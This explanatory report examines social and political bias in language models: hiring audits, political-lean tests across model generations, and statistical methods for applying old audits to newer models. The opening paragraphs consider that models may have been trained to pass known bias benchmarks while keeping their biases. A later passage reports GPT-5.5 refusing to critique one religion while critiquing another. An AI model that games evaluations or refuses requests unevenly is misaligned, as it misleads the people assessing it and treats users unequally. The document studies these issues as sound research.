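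Training on known tests could explain why some gaps have disappeared. GPT-5 mini has an almost perfectly neutral BBQ score of 0.2 on questions that give no clue to the answer. In the persona study, which has no fixed answers to memorise, it scored 0.92, higher than GPT-3.5. We would expect this pattern if developers had trained the model to pass BBQ while its associations remained. However, the two tests measure different things, and a general tendency to answer "unknown" would have the same effect without any training on BBQ.

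This explanation works less well for reversed gaps, because a model that had learned to pass a paired audit should treat both applicants equally. The preference for women also appears in an unfamiliar test. Hoffstedde and colleagues gave five models 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format, with Japanese names and instructions. On a scale from 1 to 10, the models rated women 0.16 points higher than men on average. The difference was significant for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, but not for Llama 3.3 70B. Memorised answers to American tests are unlikely to explain this preference.

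Telling the models to ignore the applicant's name and gender made little difference. Removing the name eliminated almost the whole effect, as expected when two résumés differ only in the name. Hoffstedde and colleagues mention overcorrection as a possible cause, but their experiment compared only finished models, so it cannot show at which stage the preference arose.

The evidence for overcorrection is mostly indirect. The finding that reinforcement learning reduces stereotypes shows that post-training can change a bias substantially. But the stereotypes that remained in GPT-4o mini were mostly traditional ones, so post-training had not overcorrected them in conversation. It may still have overcorrected in hiring, where the fair answer is more obvious to the people who rank the model's answers.

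Some evidence also suggests that part of the preference comes from pre-training. Elbouanani and colleagues found that models rated female politicians higher than male ones (0.075 versus −0.019), and report that their main patterns also appear in base models. If those patterns include the preference for women, post-training did not create it. But these were real politicians, and the men included far-right leaders and authoritarian rulers, so the result may reflect individual reputations. It is therefore weak evidence of how models would treat two invented applicants with the same résumé.

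Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating the hiring audit on the base and finished versions of the same open-weight models, across several generations. Base models often fail to follow instructions, but researchers could compare the models' probabilities for "yes" and "no". If overcorrection is the cause, the base versions should favour White applicants and men, and the finished versions should favour Black applicants and women. If both versions favour Black applicants and women, the preference comes from pre-training. Training on known tests should instead produce gaps close to zero for the published names and prompts but not for new ones.

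## Political lean across model generations

The political lean of chatbots has mostly kept the same direction since early 2023, at least on American questions, whereas some hiring biases have reversed from one generation of models to the next. It is harder to tell whether the political lean has grown or shrunk, because researchers have changed their tests almost as often as companies have changed their models.

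### Early scores on the Political Compass

In January 2023, researchers in Munich and Hamburg concluded that ChatGPT had a "pro-environmental, left-libertarian orientation", according to Brookings' *The politics of AI*. Such findings can become outdated quickly. The same article reports that ChatGPT refused to write a poem about Donald Trump in mid-April but wrote one about Joe Biden. In early May, it was willing to write about Trump too. OpenAI may have changed the model in between, or the answer may have varied between attempts.

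Many early studies used the Political Compass Test, which scores each respondent from −10 to +10 on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian). Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues (2024), in *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?*, gave the test 100 times to a dated snapshot of each model.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average economic score | −6.59 | −5.40 |
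| Average social score | −6.07 | −4.73 |
| Standard deviation, economic | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Standard deviation, social | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| "Strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" | 31% | 3% |

GPT-4's economic scores were to the right of GPT-3.5's, though both models were far into the left-libertarian quadrant. Sampling noise cannot explain the difference. If we pick one run of each model at random, GPT-4 has the more right-wing economic score about 91% of the time. But the snapshots date from March 1 and March 14, 2023, so the study compares two models that OpenAI offered at the same time and can't show that chatbots were moving to the right over the years.

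GPT-4 may also have held much the same positions and expressed them more mildly. The quiz's scoring formula is secret, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed it by submitting 372 random sets of answers. Eighteen statements affect the economic score, and changing the answer to one of them from one extreme to the other moves the score by 1.11 points on average. GPT-4 chose a "strongly" option 3% of the time, compared with 31% for GPT-3.5, and that gap of 28 percentage points corresponds to about five of the 18 statements. If each change from "strongly agree" to "agree" covers a quarter of the range, five such changes would move the score by 5 × 1.11 ÷ 4 = 1.4 points. That is more than the actual difference of 1.19, even without GPT-4 switching between agreeing and disagreeing on any statement. The estimate is rough because both percentages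 include runs in which the models played assigned political roles.

### Is the quiz a good measure?

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, compared the Political Compass with questions from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades. They asked 11 models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 era about 89 statements, using 30 prompt versions, and let them answer most prompts in free text. For each side, they subtracted the share of statements the model disagreed with from the share it agreed with. The overall score is

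lean = (net agreement with right-wing statements − net agreement with left-wing statements) ÷ 2.

Suppose a model agrees with 60% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, for a net agreement of 0.4. If it agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%, its net agreement is −0.2. Its lean is (−0.2 − 0.4) ÷ 2 = −0.3, on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). A model that agrees with everything scores 0, because the researchers do not count endorsing both a statement and its opposite as bias.

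Models trained to follow instructions generally leaned further left than base models. The Political Compass test exaggerated the lean of some models, including GPT-3.5, so part of GPT-3.5's score of −6.59 probably comes from the test itself. Scores also varied considerably with the prompt.

Debevc and colleagues tested eight newer open-weight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 14 languages, with 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other settings. Most of the models still leaned left-libertarian on average, but their scores changed noticeably with the instructions, language and answer format. The scores also changed noticeably when a model was asked to explain its view in free text before choosing an option.

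They also warn against reading a score near zero as moderation. Their design shuffles the answer options, so a model that answers at random scores zero on average. The smallest models scored near zero, possibly because they barely responded to the content of the statements. Zero also does not represent the views of an average voter, because the quiz has hardly changed since 2001 and its centre does not correspond to the political middle of any particular country.

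### What OpenAI and Anthropic count as bias

The companies' own tests measure something different from a position on a left-right scale. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a set of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from a liberal question in charged language to a conservative one. GPT-5 grades the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1, looking for five faults:

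- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user did not ask for that
- amplifying the user's political language
- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

OpenAI reported that GPT-5's bias score was about 30% lower than those of its predecessors. GPT-4o had scored 0.107 and o3 0.138, so the drop is only three or four hundredths of the full scale. The score also doesn't show whether GPT-5 moved left or right, because amplifying a user's anger counts as bias whether the user is conservative or liberal. Charged liberal questions did, however, produce more bias than charged conservative ones. GPT-5 also graded the answers, including its own, so the scores may understate biases it shares.

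OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. That is a share of all responses, including those on nonpolitical topics such as recipes and spreadsheets. If one response in 1,000 concerned politics, up to 10% of the political responses could show signs of bias.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay supporting the Democrats' healthcare policy and another for an essay supporting the Republicans'. A model is even-handed if it helps both sides equally well, so writing three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would lower its score. Anthropic separately measures how often a model refuses and how often it acknowledges opposing views.

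| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Claude was tested with the instructions Anthropic gives it in its own app, while GPT-5 and Gemini were tested without any. Anthropic acknowledges that these instructions can noticeably affect the results, so the gap between Claude and GPT-5 may partly reflect this difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also graded the answers. Its grades matched GPT-5's on 92% of a sample of pairs, which suggests that favouritism was limited. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes graded a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

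Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% on this measure of even-handedness, but Törnberg and Schimmel found that it leaned left on all three of their questionnaires. The results are compatible because a model can write equally good essays for both parties and still choose the Democratic answer when it has to take a side on a questionnaire.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model was slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Claude Opus 5. Its results on election integrity were slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

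### A stricter test with paired prompts

Independent researchers have also compared how models treat the two sides, with much less favourable results. For *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) at the Center for AI Safety asked models to argue for and against matching subjects, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write a similar one of Islam, offering to criticise particular doctrines and practices instead. Someone who saw only one of these answers might find it reasonable.

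A judging model checked each pair for 38 techniques, such as adding caveats for only one side, and rated it as showing no, slight or frequent bias. The resulting consistency scores, where higher is better, were 47.4% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 40.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 38.0% for GPT-5.5 and 25.2% for Grok 4.3. A model can raise this score by hedging every answer, so the researchers also scored how helpful the answers were. GPT-5.5 scored 76.3% for helpfulness.

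GPT-5 scored 89% in Anthropic's test, and GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% here. But Anthropic checked mainly whether both sides got comparable help, while Phan and colleagues also penalised subtle differences in tone and framing. The gap between the scores is therefore almost no evidence about whether OpenAI's models became less balanced from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

### Thirty-word answers to American questions

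In June 2026, the *Washington Post* tested the models behind chatbots on more than two dozen political questions, such as whether to abolish the electoral college. A journalist checked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*).

OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones once. Gemini presented both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only the left-leaning side in 43% and both sides in 57%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave even more answers with only left-leaning arguments. Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as conservative, made a left-leaning argument 12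 times as often as a right-leaning one.

The *Post* took its questions from an earlier study by researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth, in which 10,000 Americans judged the slant of chatbots' answers. Harrison (2025) reported that both Republicans and Democrats saw a left lean. The *Post* used the same instructions but limited answers to 30 words. That leaves little room for a second viewpoint, and Anthropic objected that the test does not reflect how most people use its products. But Gemini's answers covered both sides in 30 words, so the limit alone does not explain the differences between models.

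OpenAI could not replicate the findings, and Google could not reproduce Gemini's few one-sided answers. The *Post*, however, asked every question five times and found that the shares of left- and right-leaning arguments stayed fairly stable. But with so few questions, the choice of topics affects the results. If there were 25 questions, the margin of error for the 80% figure would be about 16 percentage points either way.

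### Swedish writing tasks

Voters may ask a chatbot to write something more often than they ask for its opinion. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested six models on writing tasks before Sweden's parliamentary election in September 2026. They combined 107 proposals, such as adopting the euro, with 77 tasks, such as writing a speech or a social media post. Each prompt had a neutral, a positive and a negative version, for 148,302 requests across the six models. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated each text from +2 (only supports the proposal) to −2 (only opposes it).

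With neutral prompts, OpenAI's model wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 issues. Grok 4.3 did so on only 9, and on 50 it wrote mostly texts that gave only supporting arguments. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any proposal. One likely reason is the wording of the prompts, since even the neutral version could include a request for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro".

Chalmers University of Technology, which led the study, announced that five of the six chatbots stayed in the political middle ground and only Grok stood out. Grok's pattern did differ from the others. The table shows average ratings for three proposals.

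| Proposal | Grok 4.3 | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Make health and education staff report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |

A general tendency to support whatever the prompt proposes could explain Grok's high ratings in the first and last rows, but not its opposition to a third legal gender. Grok leaned conservative in all three cases. The ratings of OpenAI's model differed from those of the other models by more than Grok's did (0.43 on average, compared with 0.35), because it wrote balanced texts where the others took a side.

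The evidence that no model favours a party is limited. For 97 of the proposals, the researchers calculated the average distance between each model's ratings and each party's position, which was always −2, −1, 1 or 2. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, with distances of 1.45 to 1.52, but no difference between parties remained significant after correction.

This measure works poorly for balanced texts. A model that always scored 0 would be at a distance of 1 from a party that only ever "agreed" or "disagreed", and 2 from one that always did so "completely". It would seem closest to the party with the mildest answers, whatever its positions. Most of the distances in the study lie between 1.5 and 1.8, so they may reflect how firmly the parties answered more than the models' politics. Human coders had also not finished checking the ratings.

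### Votes in three parliaments

Comparing models with real politicians also avoids a quiz's arbitrary zero point. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had models vote on 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from Norway's and 2,480 from Spain's. The prompts contained only what each motion demanded, not the arguments for it.

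The researchers then placed the language models and the parties on the same economic and cultural scales. Political scientists had already rated most of the parties on these scales. The researchers fitted a statistical model relating the parties' votes to their ratings, then used it to estimate ratings from the language models' votes.

In all three countries, the models' positions were near those of centre-left or centrist parties and far from those of conservative and far-right parties. In direct comparisons of votes, the models also agreed most with left-wing and centrist parties. The cultural results are less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. In the Netherlands, the models scored about 5 to 6, close to moderate or mildly traditional parties, while the progressive parties scored about 1 to 2.

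The benchmark's main weakness is its choice of models, which include GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Llama 2 7B and other small or old models but none of the leading models of 2026. A position in the middle of the map is also ambiguous, as on the Political Compass, because a model whose votes follow no party's pattern may land there. The result is good evidence that the left lean of earlier models was not confined to American questionnaires, but it provides little evidence about current models.

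### Why tests from the same year disagree

OpenAI's model was the most one-sided in the *Post*'s test in June 2026 and the most balanced in the Swedish test that summer. The tests differ in several ways, so nobody can say which difference caused the contradiction.

| Test | What the model does | What counts as bias | Does the main score show left or right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Compass | Agrees or disagrees with statements | Distance from the quiz's centre | Yes |
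| OpenAI | Answers neutral and slanted questions | Five faults in the answer | No |
| Anthropic | Helps each side with the same request | Unequal help | No |
| Phan and colleagues | Argues for and against matching subjects | Unequal tone and framing | No |
| *Washington Post* | Answers in 30 words | Arguments from only one side | Yes |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | Writes Swedish texts | Closeness to a party | Yes |
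| Parliamentary votes | Votes for or against motions | Closeness to a party | Yes |

The task probably matters most, since a small preference that decides every forced choice may hardly show in a long text.

The country matters because "left" is relative. In an American study with a similar design, all the models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that Sweden differs because it is further left, for instance on taxes and welfare. A text that supports generous public services could sound left-wing in the United States but ordinary in Sweden. But Sweden also has eight parliamentary parties instead of two major ones, which makes it harder for any single party to stand out as the closest. Another difference is that the prompts were in Swedish, and language alone can change a model's political answers.

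The way researchers count refusals can hide a bias or create one. Suppose a model writes all of 100 requested left-wing essays but only 70 of 100 right-wing ones, and all the essays it writes are equally good. Researchers who leave out refusals will find no gap, while those who count them will find a gap of 30 percentage points. Bruinsma and colleagues left refusals out of the average ratings and reported them separately. The choice made little difference in their study because the models refused only 0.9% of requests.

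The tests also differ in whether they included the instructions that shape answers in the companies' own apps. The *Post* and the Swedish team sent prompts through an API without those instructions, while Anthropic included them for some models.

### Changes in the models and changes in the tests

Only a comparison that uses the same test for both versions can show that a model has changed. Four of the studies contain one.

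| Versions compared | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Weber and colleagues | Economic score 1.19 points closer to the centre |
| GPT-4o or o3 and GPT-5 | OpenAI | Bias score about 30% lower |
| Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Slightly more even-handed |
| Grok 4.1 Fast and Grok 4.3 | Phan and colleagues | Consistency 22 percentage points lower |

The first three results point towards less bias, but two of them are companies' reports about their own products. The Grok comparison shows the largest change, towards more bias. But "Fast" models are a separate line from the full-sized ones, so part of that change may not be due to the newer version. None of the last three results shows a move to the left or right.

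Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* looked for such a move by giving seven chatbots political quizzes, and found that only Grok had changed significantly as politics in Washington shifted. This fits the Swedish results for Grok. Moa Johansson, one of the Swedish researchers, points out that Elon Musk has said he wants the model to be closer to his own views. But Grok 4.3 still gave left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones in the *Post*'s test.

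The direction of the lean on American questions is thus the part of the finding that has lasted. It appeared in ChatGPT in early 2023, in all six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested, and in models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI in June 2026. Models may lean this way partly because they adapt to the kind of person who seems to be asking, but their default answers have kept leaning the same way.

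No published score measures the lean on one scale from GPT-3.5 to the models of late 2026, so there is no comparable record of its size. Differences between companies have not lasted. Grok 4 was among the most even-handed models in Anthropic's test, while Grok 4.3 had the lowest consistency score of the leading models that Phan and colleagues tested. Google's models are a partial exception. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in Anthropic's test and wrote the second-largest number of mostly balanced texts in the Swedish study, and Gemini was by far the most balanced in the *Post*'s test.

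## Applying an old finding to a present model

Someone who cites an audit of GPT-4o as evidence of bias in GPT-6.1 Sol is predicting the behavior of a model that the audit did not test. The prediction's reliability depends mainly on how much such models differ from one another. The audit's age matters because older models are likely to differ more from present ones.

### How old the evidence is when it appears

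Many studies describe models that are already months old at publication. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) calculated the age of the newest model in each of 40 empirical studies published between July 2025 and July 2026.

| Type of publication | Studies | Median age of the newest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Journal articles | 25 | 395 days |
| Preprints | 14 | 56 days |
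| Laboratory report | 1 | 49 days |
| All | 40 | 281 days |

In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one tested model family already had a successor. Only seven gave a precise version, such as a dated snapshot, and only three clearly repeated some of their tests on a successor. Even recent papers can rely on old models. In three preprints posted on July 15, 2026, the newest models tested were 455 to 722 days old.

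Iacono chose the studies by hand to cover a wide range of tasks, so the figures do not show how common old models are across the field. They also do not show how fast findings become wrong, because Iacono measured the age of the models and did not retest them. The "half-lives" in the title are a metaphor, and the audit gives no basis for a rule such as "a bias finding loses half its value in nine months."

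Larger studies have found similar delays. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, analysed 11,628 records from the medical research database PubMed. Among studies whose newest named model could be dated, the average time from that model's release to publication rose from 4 months in early 2023 to 18 months in spring 2026. Some of this rise may be an artefact, because they count "ChatGPT" and GPT-3.5 as one family, and a 2025 study of "ChatGPT" may have used GPT-4o. Randomised trials, the most rigorous studies in the collection, tested some of the oldest models, with a median age of 21 months. Only half of the trials that named a model specified the version.

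Readers often cannot tell how old a result is. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 evaluations of language models in medicine, law, coding and other fields. Of the papers whose full text they could analyse, only 18.4% gave the date of the test. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested, which makes it easy to cite a result for GPT-4o mini as evidence about any later chatbot. But they also warn that a result from an older model is not necessarily wrong, since a newer model might have given the same result.

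### A timeline for one model

A model's training data end months before its release. GPT-6 Astra's end on April 30, 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, and OpenAI released the model on September 3. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety tests.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page gives enough dates for a longer timeline. The dates for the preprint and the journal article are estimates based on the assumption that researchers publish on this model at the same pace as in Iacono's sample.

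| Event | Date | Months since the training data ended |
|---|---|---|
| Training data end | January 2026 | 0 |
| Release | June 9, 2026 | 4 |
| Typical preprint, 56 days after release | August 4, 2026 | 6 |
| Earliest possible retirement | June 9, 2027 | 16 |
| Typical journal article, 395 days after release | July 9, 2027 | 17 |

The typical journal article would therefore appear a month after Anthropic may have retired the model. Even the typical preprint would describe the newest Fable model for only four weeks, because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a cutoff of June 2026 for Fable 5.1, so the new model learned from about five more months of text than its predecessor.

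These cutoff dates are approximate. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) point out in *FinCutBench* that providers define them differently. Instead of relying on the stated dates, they test models on financial facts from successive months to find where the models' knowledge fades. Asking a model for its own cutoff date is unreliable. In tests for *LLMLagBench* (2025), Grok 4 gave its cutoff as November 2023, a year earlier than the date stated by its developer, xAI.

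The training cutoff matters most for biases that depend on recent events, such as a model's view of a particular politician. For hiring bias, a change in post-training probably matters more than a few extra months of text.

### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

Researchers who combine several results often use a random-effects model. It assumes that each case has its own true effect, which differs from the overall average:

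true effect in one case = average + that case's own deviation.

The variance of these deviations is τ² (tau squared). It measures real differences between cases, after the researcher has removed sampling noise. Two intervals follow from it:

confidence interval = average ± c × SE

prediction interval = average ± c × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average. For 95% intervals, c is about 1.96 when there are many results and larger when there are few.

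The confidence interval shows where the average probably lies. The prediction interval describes "the range of true effects expected in a future study or setting" (Noma and Schwarzer, 2026, *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation*). It is wider because it also allows for how far a new case may differ from the average. Testing more models shrinks the standard error (SE) of the average towards zero but does not reduce τ², the variance in true effects between models. Similarly, measuring a million people gives a very precise average height, but the next person may still be tall or short.

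Facchini reports the figures needed for both intervals. Across 36 combinations of six models and six startup pitches, the average premium for founders from elite universities was d = 0.49, with a confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.56 and a τ² of 0.046. The standard error is (0.56 − 0.42) ÷ (2 × 1.96) = 0.036, so the prediction interval is

0.49 ± 1.96 × √(0.046 + 0.036²) = 0.49 ± 0.43, or 0.06 to 0.92.

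This range is about six times as wide as the confidence interval. Facchini calculates that real differences account for 98.4% of the variation between the 36 results, so larger samples would hardly narrow the range. A new model would probably favour elite graduates too, but the effect could be anywhere from negligible to large.

One of the 36 results lies just outside the interval, GPT-5.6 Sol's premium of −0.01 when the startup was in climate technology. About two results in 36 should fall outside a 95% interval, so this is no reason to distrust the formula.

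### Six models are fewer than 36 results

The 36 results come from only six models, which is a better reason for caution. Each model's six results tend to be similar, but the averages per model ranged from 0.17 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.72 for Claude Fable 5.1. The formula treats all 36 results as independent, so it understates the uncertainty about a seventh model.

The most cautious approach is to count them as only six results. The standard error then rises to √(0.046 ÷ 6) = 0.088 and c rises to 2.78, which gives

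0.49 ± 2.78 × √(0.046 + 0.088²) = 0.49 ± 0.64, or −0.15 to 1.13.

This interval includes zero. It is probably too wide, because results for different pitches add some information, but 0.06 to 0.92 is too narrow.

Another check uses only the sign of each model's premium. Facchini tested ten models over the three dates of the audit, and all ten showed a positive premium with the original pitch. If only 74% of all models had a positive premium, the probability that ten models picked at random would all have one is 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%. The result is therefore good evidence that most models share the bias, but it cannot rule out exceptions in as many as a quarter of them. Several of the ten also come from the same provider, which weakens the evidence further.

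The standard formula needs only a published average, standard error and τ², but *pimeta* (2021) notes that the resulting interval may contain the true value less often than it should when there are few studies or the differences between them are small. This happens because τ² is itself an estimate. Kronthaler and Held (2025), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method*, allow for this uncertainty. In their simulations with more than three studies, 95% intervals usually contained the true value about as often as intended, though such intervals can still be too wide to be useful.

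### The racial gap with and without the 2023 model

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models with the same hiring prompt, so their results suit the same calculation. Positive gaps favour White applicants. For the 13 models released since 2024, the gaps have an average of −0.788 points and a variance of 0.625. Sampling noise accounts for about 0.030 of that variance, which leaves a τ² of 0.595. The standard error of the average is √(0.625 ÷ 13) = 0.219, and c is 2.20 for 13 results. The prediction interval is

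−0.788 ± 2.20 × √(0.595 + 0.219²) = −0.788 ± 1.765, or −2.55 to 0.98.

The table compares this with two other choices of evidence.

| Models included | Average gap | Confidence interval | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo alone (2023) | +2.12 | 1.82 to 2.43 | cannot be calculated |
| All 14 | −0.58 | −1.21 to 0.05 | −3.00 to 1.84 |
| The 13 released since 2024 | −0.79 | −1.27 to −0.31 | −2.55 to 0.98 |

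Anyone who had relied on GPT-3.5-turbo alone would have expected its successors to favour White applicants. The measured gaps of all 13 later models are in the opposite direction, nine of them clearly. The narrow confidence interval for GPT-3.5-turbo, 1.82 to 2.43, was no guide to later models because it covers only the uncertainty about GPT-3.5-turbo itself. Predicting the gap in another model requires an estimate of τ², which a single model cannot provide.

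Leaving out GPT-3.5-turbo narrows the prediction interval and shifts it towards favouring Black applicants. Excluding the model is defensible because developers have changed their post-training since 2023, but not because its result looks odd. The interval includes zero either way, so we can't tell from it which group a new model would favour. Based on the newer models, a small gap in either direction would not be surprising under this prompt, but a gap of 2 points in favour of White applicants would be.

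The calculation also assumes that the true gaps follow a bell curve. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* (2018) cautions that this may not hold in practice, and it fits poorly here, since Llama 3.1 8B has a gap of −3.01, outside the interval for all 13 models. The interval for the other 12 would be −1.56 to 0.36, a little over half as wide, so one unusual model can greatly widen a forecast based on about a dozen.

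With even fewer models, the forecast becomes too uncertain to be useful. The results for the four models released in 2024 give an average of −1.03 and a prediction interval of −7.4 to 5.3. All nine later results had the same sign as that average, but the interval includes both positive and negative values, so it could not have predicted the sign.

### Counting old data at a fraction of their weight

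A prediction interval describes a model that nobody has tested. Often there is also a small test of the present model, and the question is how much an old audit should add to it. Bayesian statistics offers a rule called the power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000:

p(θ | old data, a) ∝ p(old data | θ)^a × p₀(θ).

Here θ is the unknown quantity, such as the share of split pairs that favour group A, ∝ means "is proportional to", and p₀(θ) is what the analyst believed about θ before seeing any data. The fraction a sets how much the old data count, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (in full). For yes-or-no data, raising the probability to the power a has the same effect as multiplying the old counts by a.

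In the invented hiring audit, 62 pairs split, with 42 favouring A and 20 favouring B. Suppose a quick test of the successor produces 12 split pairs, of which 5 favour A and 7 favour B. A common starting belief adds half a pair to each side, so the estimated share in favour of A is

(42a + 5 + 0.5) ÷ (62a + 12 + 1).

| Fraction a | Old pairs counted | Estimated share favouring A | Probability that the successor favours A |
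|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 6.2 | 51% | 52% |
| 0 | 0 | 42% | 28% |

The same data make a bias towards A almost certain or rather unlikely, depending on a.

### Who chooses the fraction

The analyst has to choose the fraction and justify it. Each old audit can have its own fraction, so an audit of a 2023 model can count for less than one from this year. *From priors to performance* (2026) contrasts this fixed choice with methods that estimate the fraction from how well the old and new data agree. However, twelve new split pairs contain little information about agreement. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, also cites a proof that one widely used method discounts old data even when they match the new data perfectly.

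Reznik derives the fraction that gives the best predictions on average. For a single unknown share, it is

a = 1 ÷ (2ND + 1),

where N is the number of old observations and D measures how much the old model differs from the new one. If the true shares are p for the old model and q for the new one,

D = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

If the models are identical, D is 0 and a is 1. If they differ, the old data are worth at most 1 ÷ (2D) new observations, however large the old audit was.

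In the hiring audit, 68.3% of GPT-3.5-turbo's 1,396 split pairs favoured the White applicant, compared with 42.0% of GPT-4o mini's. Treating these measured shares as the true ones gives D = 0.141 and a limit of 1 ÷ 0.282 = 3.6, so all 1,396 split pairs from the older model are worth fewer than four of GPT-4o mini's own as evidence about GPT-4o mini. The shares for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5 are much closer, at 41.4% and 40.7%. The best fraction for these two models is 0.81, so Claude's 975 split pairs would be worth about 790 of Qwen's own as evidence about Qwen.

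Calculating D requires the present model's true result, which is unknown, so the analyst has to use earlier models' results on the same test to estimate how much models usually differ. Reznik shows that a rough estimate is enough, because using even twice the best fraction does little harm.

The τ² from the hiring audit provides such an estimate. If two models come from the same varied population, the difference between their true gaps has a variance of 2τ². The old audit's result then deserves the fraction

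a = SE² ÷ (SE² + 2τ²).

DeepSeek-V3.1 had a gap of −1.04 points, with an SE² of 0.038. With a τ² of 0.595, a is 0.038 ÷ 1.228 = 0.03, so its 24,024 pairs count as about 735. Based on this one audit, the 95% range for another recent model is −1.04 ± 1.96 × √1.228, or −3.2 to 1.1 points. Because this range includes zero, even an audit this large and precise is not enough to tell which group another recent model favours.

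An accuser has a motive to choose a high fraction, and a provider has a motive to choose a low one. Analysts can limit the effect of these motives by fixing the fraction before they see the new results and by also reporting the results under several other fractions. If the conclusion changes as much as in the invented example, it depends mainly on the old audit.

### What should raise or lower reliance

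A prediction interval covers only the kinds of variation present in the evidence behind it. If all the tested models come from one company, for example, τ² does not include differences between companies, and the interval will be too narrow for a model from another company.

Results from several providers also contain more independent information than the same number of results from one provider. Suppose that results have a correlation of 0.5 between models from the same provider and 0 between models from different providers. Then n models from one provider give as much information as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × 0.5) unrelated models. Twelve models from one provider are equivalent to 12 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 1.8 unrelated models, while three models from each of four providers are equivalent to 4 × 3 ÷ 2 = 6.

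A model's predecessor is often, but not reliably, the best guide to its bias. In the hiring audit, the racial gaps of Anthropic's two models differed by 0.35 points and those of Google's two by 0.30, but those of Meta's two Llama models, released four months apart, differed by 2.85.

Evidence from several model generations matters because an old finding applies to a present model only if the bias has lasted. Testing ten models from the same month can show that a bias is common, but not that it survives retraining. The elite-university premium kept the same sign from each model to its successor and the racial gap did not, so an old finding about the racial gap should be discounted more.

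A finding also deserves more weight if it holds under several prompts. Gao and colleagues gave every model the same short prompt, so their results contain no variation from wording or context. When Karvonen and Marks added details about the employer, three commercial models favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points, far outside the interval of −2.55 to 0.98. That interval was a forecast for a new model with the old prompt and did not account for a change of prompt. Testing six pitches, as Facchini did, partly guards against this error, although all six used the same basic format.

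An interval based on yes-or-no hiring decisions cannot predict a gap in recommended salaries. How often a finding needs updating also depends on the type of claim. Iacono proposes that rankings and statements about what AI can or cannot do need updating most often, whereas a pattern of errors may persist after the score has changed.

An old finding is less likely to hold for a present model if developers have probably tried to remove the bias. They have good reason to work on racial and gender bias in hiring and on political balance, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish their own measurements of political bias. A developer may have changed such a bias since it was measured, possibly by overcorrecting it. University prestige attracts less attention, which might explain why the premium for prestigious universities persisted while the racial gap reversed, though two cases are too few to establish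 a rule.

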